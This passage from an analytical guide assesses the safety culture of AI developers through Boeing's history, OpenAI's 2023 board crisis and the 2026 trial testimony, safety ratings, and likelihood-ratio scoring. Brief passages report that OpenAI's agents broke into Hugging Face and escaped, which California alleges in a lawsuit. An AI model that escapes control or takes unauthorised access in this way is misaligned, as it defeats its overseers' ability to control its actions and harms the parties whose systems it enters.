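### Boeing after 1997

The most evidence on how a change of leaders affects safety comes from Boeing. In August 1997 it took over McDonnell Douglas, a struggling rival, whose chief executive, Harry Stonecipher, became Boeing's president and later ran the company. Critics say he and his colleagues made a company once run by engineers preoccupied with costs and the share price. Boeing's engineers went on strike for 40 days in 2000, and the following year the company moved its headquarters from Seattle, where it designed its airliners, to Chicago. Stonecipher said in 2004 that he had meant to change the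 culture so that Boeing would run like a business rather than a great engineering firm.

Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, according to Fox Business' *Boeing management, employees had 'disconnect' on safety, panel finds*. In 2021 a Delaware judge let a shareholders' lawsuit over the crashes go ahead, partly because no Boeing board committee had been responsible for monitoring aircraft safety. Under Schein's checklist, the lack of such a committee is a failure of attention by the board.

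The merger may still be the wrong explanation. Phil Condit, who agreed to it and moved the headquarters, joined Boeing as an engineer in the 1960s. Dennis Muilenburg, who led the company when both aircraft crashed, started there as an intern in 1985. James McNerney, who launched the MAX in 2011, came from 3M and General Electric. He was responding to a more efficient Airbus that Boeing's customers were already ordering, and that pressure would have existed without the merger. Boeing also had safety problems before the 1997 merger. Rudder faults brought down two 737s, in 1991 and 1994.

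Particular decisions are easier to trace than a merger's effect on culture. The FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report* (2024), from the review of Boeing that Congress ordered after the crashes, gives one example. When Boeing developed the 757 and 767, its specialists in how pilots use a flight deck were the best in the industry. Reorganisation, decentralisation, job cuts and the relocation of the headquarters then eroded their influence. Someone approved each of those decisions on a known date, so an investigator could ask how they expected it to affect safety.

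The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. It found a "disconnect" between senior management and other staff on safety culture. Many employees couldn't describe the company's safety programme, and some doubted it would last. Boeing had reorganised the unit of engineers who approve designs on the regulator's behalf, which gave managers fewer opportunities to punish them. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the ranking that decides who goes on unpaid leave first.

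Boeing's executive pay was more revealing. Product safety made up a third of an operational score weighted at 15%, so it contributed 5 points to a 2022 bonus that paid out at 116% of target. Safety therefore accounted for about 4% of the award. In 2024, after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, Boeing based 60% of the annual bonus in its airliner business on safety and quality. The change is welcome, but a growth-led company in that much trouble would probably have done the same.

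The panel also noted that in August 2023 Boeing changed "we make safety our top priority" in its policy to "safety is our foundation". This is much weaker evidence than the bonus, because a company can reword a slogan for many reasons. The panel's own experience of Boeing is stronger evidence than the rewording. Employees asked the visiting experts hardly any questions, even though the company's motto for staff was "Seek, Speak & Listen".

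### OpenAI's board crisis

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it said only that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned five days later. The details emerged mainly in the spring of 2026, when most of the participants testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the non-profit's mission to enrich themselves.

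Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he compiled a 52-page document of evidence for what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Helen Toner, another director, said there was no single cause and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). A third director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the board had heard that other people were copying Altman's dishonesty (Piedmont Exedra). If she is right, Altman was teaching by example in the way Schein describes.

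In the testimony most relevant to safety, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Asked whether that was true, she answered "no", according to Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026). But Murati had also wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared that the company would fall apart, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

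Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". In March 2024, a law firm hired by OpenAI's new directors had concluded that the old board fired him because it had lost trust in him, not because it was concerned about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that his conduct didn't require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. The firm's conclusion is compatible with Murati's account, because a board that can't rely on what its chief executive says about safety reviews has a safety problem even if every model so far has been harmless.

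Several witnesses had interests of their own. Sutskever and Murati each run a competing start-up, although Sutskever also held about $7 billion in OpenAI shares, which gave him good reason not to damage the company. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026), and it never ruled on the allegations themselves. Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026).

If Murati's account is accurate, the chief executive misdescribed a safety review. That might happen at about 10% of safety-led companies and 30% of growth-led ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of one third for the company being safety-led. The legal department's messages from that week could raise or lower this ratio substantially.

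Schein recommends watching an organisation most closely when someone defies its leader, so the aftermath is also informative. Toner and McCauley left the board when Altman returned. Sutskever and Murati left the company within a year, though both may simply have wanted to start their own companies. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

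The crisis may well have taught OpenAI's staff, unintentionally, to regard a strong board as a danger. They saw the board exercise its authority and nearly destroy the company in a weekend. Sutskever himself signed the letter asking for Altman's return, to prevent that. Schein describes a crisis with a similar lasting effect at a company that almost went bankrupt making products that were too good and too expensive. Years later its customers wanted high quality again, but the company couldn't bring itself to provide it. Only interviews or a survey could establish whether OpenAI's staff drew such a lesson.

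### Inside OpenAI in 2025

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year, gives a friendlier account in *Reflections on OpenAI*. The company grew from about 1,000 people to more than 3,000 while he was there. He describes a strong bias towards action, with small groups starting projects without asking permission, and he says leaders rose mainly by having good ideas and carrying them out. He thought everyone he met was trying to do the right thing.

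His team of about 17 built Codex, a coding agent, in seven weeks, working until about midnight most nights and on most weekends. When the team needed experienced engineers to meet the launch date, two arrived the next day. A useful comparison would be how long a safety team waits when it asks for two engineers. For a consumer product, he writes, "everything is measured in terms of 'pro subs'", meaning paying subscribers. Many of the engineers came from Meta, and OpenAI reminded him of early Meta.

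French-Owen also says that safety was "more of a thing than you might guess" from the company's critics. Many people worked on it, mostly on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons, and less on AI systems that seek power. He had no obvious grievance or reason to flatter the company, but he worked on products and saw little of how leaders settled arguments about risk. On Schein's checklist, his account suggests that growth drove what the company measured and whom it promoted, though it also made a real effort on safety.

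OpenAI's staffing decisions since then give mixed evidence. In February 2026 it recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead its preparedness work. Altman said the appointment would let him "sleep better tonight", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. By October the company had dissolved the Preparedness team.

### Leaders at the other developers

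Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI, and they attract recruits who share their worries about AI. Schein warns that founders tend to favour candidates who resemble their existing staff. Hiring this way probably makes Anthropic's concern for safety durable, but it also protects the founders' other assumptions. Someone who thinks nobody should build frontier models is unlikely to apply, so the belief that Anthropic must stay at the frontier may meet little opposition inside the company.

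Dario Amodei's reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation counts in Amodei's favour. He told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him", and Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, later held the remark against him, according to *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026). The careers of critics who stay will be better evidence, because it is easier to be generous to a critic who has already left.

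An assessor of Google DeepMind has to examine both the laboratory's leaders and Google's. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking more legal independence from Google, which ended the talks in 2021. In 2023, in the rush that followed ChatGPT, Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI research group and said the merger would speed up its progress. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google that year to speak freely about AI's dangers. Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025), in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, find it telling that he felt he had to leave. But Hinton said at the time that Google had acted very responsibly, so his departure is better evidence of the constraints on any prominent employee than of what Google's leaders are like.

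In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that Meta ran a greater risk by being too slow to reach superintelligence. NPR had reported that May that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of the risks its products pose to users. Automation can be sensible for routine changes, but together with Meta's enormous pay offers to AI researchers that summer, the plan suggests that Zuckerberg is economizing on risk review while spending heavily to move faster.

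Little first-hand evidence about xAI's culture is public, so this assessment relies on Musk's conduct elsewhere. An OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). This happened in OpenAI's early years, and a single insult is weak evidence. Schein would still take it seriously, because everyone who hears such a remark learns what happens to people who question the boss. Campbell conceded under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers that she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, but she called this speculative. There is even less public evidence of how the founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI and the managers of Alibaba treat dissent.

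Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models in September 2026. THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above capability and requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. For now, the code belongs with the formal statements at the bottom of Schein's list. Microsoft's past conduct is a reason for caution. It once tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without first getting approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. The code will mean more if Microsoft holds back a profitable agent because the agent resists being switched off.

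### Leaders who warn of catastrophe and still build

Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. Nolan gives Amodei's estimate as 10% to 25% and describes it as the chance that AI destroys humanity, which is a narrower outcome. Musk has given similar figures. In 2023, Amodei, Altman and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Moreno asked Amodei how he could invite Americans to invest in a product that he says might lead to their extinction.

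Many of these leaders would answer that somebody else would build it anyway, and less carefully. Suppose Amodei thinks the risk is 25% with Anthropic in the field and would be 28% without it. If he is right, he makes the world safer by continuing. But if Anthropic's presence mainly makes its rivals hurry, the risk without it might be 22%, and he makes the world more dangerous. Outsiders therefore can't judge from the 25% figure alone whether he should continue. They would also need the estimate without Anthropic, which leaders rarely publish.

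The claim to be the safer developer has a troubling history, because each founder who made it added a competitor. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI partly because they didn't trust Google to control the technology. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI, Musk started xAI as an alternative to both OpenAI and Google, and Sutskever set up Safe Superintelligence. They can't all be right that they are more careful than the others. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how both men presented themselves as defenders of safety at the 2026 trial.

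Self-interest is a simpler explanation, since leading an AI company brings wealth and influence whatever happens later. Amodei's pledge to give away most of his shares is evidence against greed, but not against a desire for influence. Leaders may also find it hard to abandon a choice they made themselves. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students gave more money to a failing division if they had chosen to fund it earlier. Some leaders may also disagree with the pessimists because they think the danger is small or expect AI to cure enough diseases to justify the risk.

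| Explanation | Conduct it predicts | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Others would do worse | Helping or yielding to a more careful rival | Racing a rival that outsiders judge more careful |
| Self-interest | Backing rules that mainly burden competitors | Giving up control or wealth for nothing in return |
| Commitment to earlier choices | New reasons for the same plan whenever the old ones fail | Obeying a stopping rule written years before |
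| Real disagreement about risk | Private forecasts that match public ones | Internal memos far more alarmed than the speeches |

OpenAI's 2018 charter allows an unusually direct test of the first explanation. In it, the company promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. In November 2023 the directors who had dismissed Altman discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever said he was "not excited" by the idea. The merger did not happen, and no leader of a frontier developer has since offered to stand aside for a rival.

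Musk's conduct fits self-interest somewhat better than concern about careless rivals. In March 2023, about two weeks after registering xAI as a company, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He might reply that he needed a laboratory in case the pause never came. In 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown he had earlier thought untenable, which is some evidence that he isn't merely committed to an old plan, though Anthropic is still building AI models.

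### When founders leave

Founders who keep control can turn down money that ordinary managers would feel obliged to take, as Anthropic's founders did when they refused the Pentagon's terms. They can also plan beyond the next few quarters, and they have personal reputations to protect. A hired chief executive who delayed a launch for six months might lose the job before anyone knew whether the delay was wise.

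The case against founder control is that nobody can correct the founder. Schein writes that changing a harmful culture is exceptionally difficult while the founder remains in charge. Subordinates tolerate a powerful founder's contradictions and develop routines to work around them. At DEC, engineers would agree with the founder, Ken Olsen, in a meeting, then tell Schein in the corridor that they planned to do something else. If an AI developer's staff worked around the chief executive like this, the company could have excellent rules but no reliable way to know which ones people followed.

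Succession makes the problem worse. Altman testified that OpenAI's co-founders once asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company if he died, and that Musk suggested it might pass to his children. Altman has reason to make Musk look bad, but the question of who takes over applies to any company that depends on one person's judgement. Anthropic's prospectus lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business.

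A culture can outlast the leader who established it if it has become part of the routine. William Boeing left his company in 1934, and its reputation for engineering lasted for decades. At Alcoa, an aluminium producer, chief executive Paul O'Neill made safety the first item at every meeting, and injuries continued to fall after he retired in 2000. However, Alcoa could count its injuries every month, so a successor who lost interest would soon have seen them rise, whereas an AI developer that neglected the gravest risks would have no such warning.

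An assessor can check release records while a founder is still chief executive, to see whether a safety team has ever held back a model in the founder's absence and whether that decision stood when the founder returned.

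## Using published ratings and combining the evidence

Anyone judging a developer without seeing its release records can start with published ratings of AI companies. These ratings cover different mixes of documents and conduct, so a company can do well on one and badly on another.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded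 the areas they knew best, from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3), and could weight the indicators within each area as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area scores.

Anthropic came first with a C+. On existential safety, the best grade was a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI shared. The points are more useful than the letter grades, because xAI missed a D− by 0.05 points and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. The order of the top four companies doesn't depend much on the weights. It would stay the same if only governance and existential safety counted, with Anthropic at about 2.2 points, OpenAI at 1.7, Google DeepMind at 1.4 and Meta at 0.7.

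The index covers some conduct as well as documents. Its reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies. But the institute can't verify companies' own reports and has to assume they are truthful. It also acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure. The evidence stops before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the grades don't reflect that incident or anything the companies have done since.

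### Ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks. It last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its staff set out their method in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), which scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores range from 0% for a criterion the framework doesn't mention to 100% for one it fulfils to the highest possible standard. The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

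The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational because the older industries took decades to develop these practices. A company that combined the best passage on each criterion from the twelve frameworks would score 54%.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Framework score, December 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
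| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| Alibaba | D− (0.87) | No framework |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No framework |

Neither rating covers Moonshot AI. Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 policy, so it doesn't reflect the company's later retreat from its promise to pause.

SaferAI rates Meta's framework slightly above Google DeepMind's because Meta's describes more explicitly how a model might cause a catastrophe and how the company will monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's framework also contains more phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The index puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta because it also counts research and testing. Where the index agrees with SaferAI's rating, it adds less evidence than it appears to, because it grades frameworks using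 SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence.

### The scores for risk culture

Three of the 65 criteria concern culture. "Tone from the top" covers leaders' stated commitment to managing risk, "risk culture" covers attention to risk in daily work, and "speak-up culture" covers whether staff can report concerns safely.

| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Average |
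|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 7% |
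| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on risk culture. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored 75%. Its framework describes making risk awareness part of engineers' daily work, interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs, and holding regular safety drills. Anthropic scored 50% for compulsory training in information security. xAI received the same score for saying it may survey employees about important future developments in AI.

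These scores all rate the text of a document. Stelling and colleagues deliberately took the frameworks at face value and didn't investigate whether NVIDIA holds the drills it describes. They warn that their method may overrate companies that make detailed promises and don't keep them. A growth-led company could quickly write the same sentences as NVIDIA. Records of the drills, with a list of what the company changed after each one, would be much better evidence.

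xAI is the clearest example of the problem. Its average for culture is the second highest in the study and almost three times OpenAI's. Yet xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after promising in its framework to share test results, and the index's reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

OpenAI's low score may mislead in the opposite direction. It got 25% for speak-up culture because its framework doesn't promise to protect people from retaliation for reporting concerns. But the study ignores separate whistleblower policies, and OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies in the index that have published one. The text of a policy also can't show whether OpenAI was fair to the three researchers it dismissed in October.

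A company's total score is even less informative about its culture. The risk culture criterion carries less than 1% of the weight, so NVIDIA's score of 75% on it adds only about 0.6 percentage points to its total of 16%.

### Whether companies kept their promises

Comparing promises with conduct avoids some of these problems. Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. But the researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it.

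The promises made in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check because each company had to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that hadn't published one, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks, and xAI removed the thresholds from the final version in August. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils responsible for oversight, but its next version mentioned only an "appropriate governance function". Neither company clearly explained its changes. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, but it published long arguments for doing so, which lets outsiders judge whether its reasons are good.

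The index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it.

Some promises now have legal force. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on losing control of its models. The accusation comes from a critic, but it is easy to test, since OpenAI can point to the assessments if they exist.

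Altman's promise in September to give outside researchers employee-like access is harder to score. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two days later, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the promise. Even restricted assessors may be able to compare a company's documents with its practice, which someone rating it from outside can't do. None of the twelve frameworks included a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. If one of the four organisations publishes a damaging report that OpenAI hasn't altered, that will be better evidence than a higher grade in the next index.

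### A report card by OpenAI's critics

The *OpenAI Report Card* of October 2026 assesses OpenAI against the duties in its agreement with California. It finds that OpenAI "met the minimum requirements" for control by the non-profit but not the intent. It also says that OpenAI removed the word "safety" from its mission statement and has since dismantled safety teams.

The authors are probably EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations. They mention their own May 2026 letter to California's attorney general, and the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes such a letter from the coalition, asking him to revisit the agreement. They were unlikely to award a good mark, because they write that it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit.

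Their facts can still be right, so an assessor should check each one. They report that Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, a figure from a court filing. Their claim that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team is less certain. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that OpenAI says the team remains. Until someone establishes what its members now do, it is safer to count three closed safety teams than four.

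Other critics have given OpenAI more credit. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the final arrangement a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, though still contrary to its charitable mission. After the Hugging Face incident, Not For Private Gain (2026) argued that the non-profit must answer for how OpenAI handled it, because the non-profit kept full control over safety and security.

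In November, California sued OpenAI and its Foundation over the incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and blames the company's internal culture. So far these are only one side's allegations.

### Values, silence and writing for the test

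Raters' own views affect the grades. One of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute itself, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could take great care over its models and still reject that ban. Another indicator covers military work, which some people consider a duty and others think is shameful. SaferAI discloses a different kind of conflict. It helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in SaferAI's study. An assessor who disagrees with the raters can regrade their evidence.

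Missing answers also lower grades, because returning the Future of Life Institute's survey is itself an indicator and a silent company gives the reviewers less to credit. Five of the nine companies returned it. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, in xAI's case for the first time. If 80% of safety-led companies and 60% of growth-led ones would reply, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.5. It would halve the odds that a company is safety-led, which matters but is not conclusive.

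Answering can also hurt a company. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its internal use of models, saying the testing finished after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers criticised OpenAI for finishing the testing that late, though rivals that didn't disclose this may have done the same.

Chinese companies may also publish less because they see less need for voluntary policies. Chinese law requires developers to register algorithms and, in many cases, to pass a security assessment before launch. The institute explained these rules to its reviewers, but DeepSeek's F still partly reflects how little the company publishes.

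Companies can also raise their scores by rewriting their frameworks. A company with the median framework could go from 18% to 54% by copying its peers' best passages, without running any more tests. California's law gives lawyers the opposite incentive, because a company can face fines of up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Changing "will" to "may" lowers both the score and the legal risk. Changes in a score may therefore reflect the drafting more than the company's conduct, and ratings are most useful as a guide to facts worth checking.

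### Combining several observations

Once an assessor has checked the facts, the likelihood ratios can be multiplied together:

new odds = starting odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3.

Suppose a developer disclosed an incident it could have hidden (likelihood ratio 2), kept a powerful model off general sale for three months (ratio 3), and dismissed a safety researcher in disputed circumstances (ratio 0.5). Starting from even odds, the odds that the company is safety-led become 1 × 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3, or 3 to 1, which is an estimated probability of 75%.

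This multiplication is valid only if, among companies of the same kind, one observation doesn't make another more likely. The company may have disclosed the incident and withheld the model for the same reason, such as protecting a brand that sells on safety. Suppose 60% of safety-led companies and 20% of growth-led ones would withhold the model, and 80% of those that did so in each group would also disclose the incident. Both events would then happen at 48% of safety-led companies and 16% of growth-led ones, giving a combined ratio of 3, not 6. Treating them as one observation with a ratio of 3 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%. If the disclosure still added a little evidence, with a ratio of 1.5, the probability would be 69%.

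| Starting estimate | Starting odds | All three counted separately | First two counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 43% | 27% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 75% | 60% |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 92% | 86% |

A sceptic and an optimist can therefore agree on every ratio and still reach opposite conclusions, because they start from different estimates of the share of AI developers that is safety-led. Nobody knows that share, so reporting the result for several starting estimates is more honest than defending one.

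The ratios are uncertain too. If the first could reasonably be between 1.5 and 2.5, the second between 2 and 4, and the third between 0.4 and 0.7, then starting from even odds, the final probability could be anywhere from 55% to 88%. Adding a company's grade in the index as a fourth observation would usually make the estimate worse, because the grade already reflects many of the same facts.

### Common errors

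An assessor who has evidence about only one team should judge only that team, not the whole company. OpenAI's product engineers and safety researchers, for example, describe the company very differently, and both descriptions may be accurate.

Judging a company by one leader is just as risky, because the company may not act in line with what that leader says. The index's reviewers saw a gap between the public warnings of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and the conduct of Google, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy".

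A single scandal, such as the Hugging Face incident, can dominate an assessment because it is vivid. The assessor should give separate ratios to the failure, the response and any earlier warnings, and then adjust for the causes they share.

People also judge a company they admire more leniently than its rivals. Four companies have weakened their pledges to pause, for example, and an admirer of one may call its decision realistic and the others' a betrayal. One remedy is to ask a colleague to score the evidence with the companies' names removed. Famous cases will still be recognisable, so the assessor should also score every company on one question before moving to the next.

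### An assessment form

The assessor writes the date, the company or team under assessment, and the starting estimate at the top of the form. On each line, the assessor records a likelihood ratio with a low and a high value, the source of the evidence, and any other line that may share its cause. A line with no evidence gets a ratio of 1, unless the lack of evidence is surprising.

| Line | Question | Finding that would favour "safety-led" | Finding that would favour "growth-led" |
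|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Who gains if a launch goes ahead on time? | The people who approve launches lose no pay or bonus after a delay | Their bonuses, or the company's financing, depend on a launch date |
| Authority | Who can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes? | Minutes of a release stopped that way | A release that skipped a required approval |
| Competition | What changes when a rival launches? | Test plans keep their length | Managers shorten tests within days |
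| Costly decisions | What has the company given up without being forced to? | It held back a finished model when it had chips and customers for it | Records show that a shortage of chips caused the delay |
| Dissent | What happened to people who objected? | An objection changed a launch, and the objector was later promoted | The company dismissed objectors for conduct that earned others a warning |
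| Incidents | Whom did the company tell, and when? | It disclosed a serious incident that outsiders were unlikely to discover | Managers told staff to keep one quiet |
| Leadership | What do leaders reward and tolerate? | A safety team's veto stood after the founder objected | A leader misdescribed a safety review to colleagues |

The assessor should fill in a new form after a stock market listing, a change of chief executive or a serious incident, and keep the old one. Comparing the two makes it easier to see whether the company has changed or only the assessor's opinion of it.
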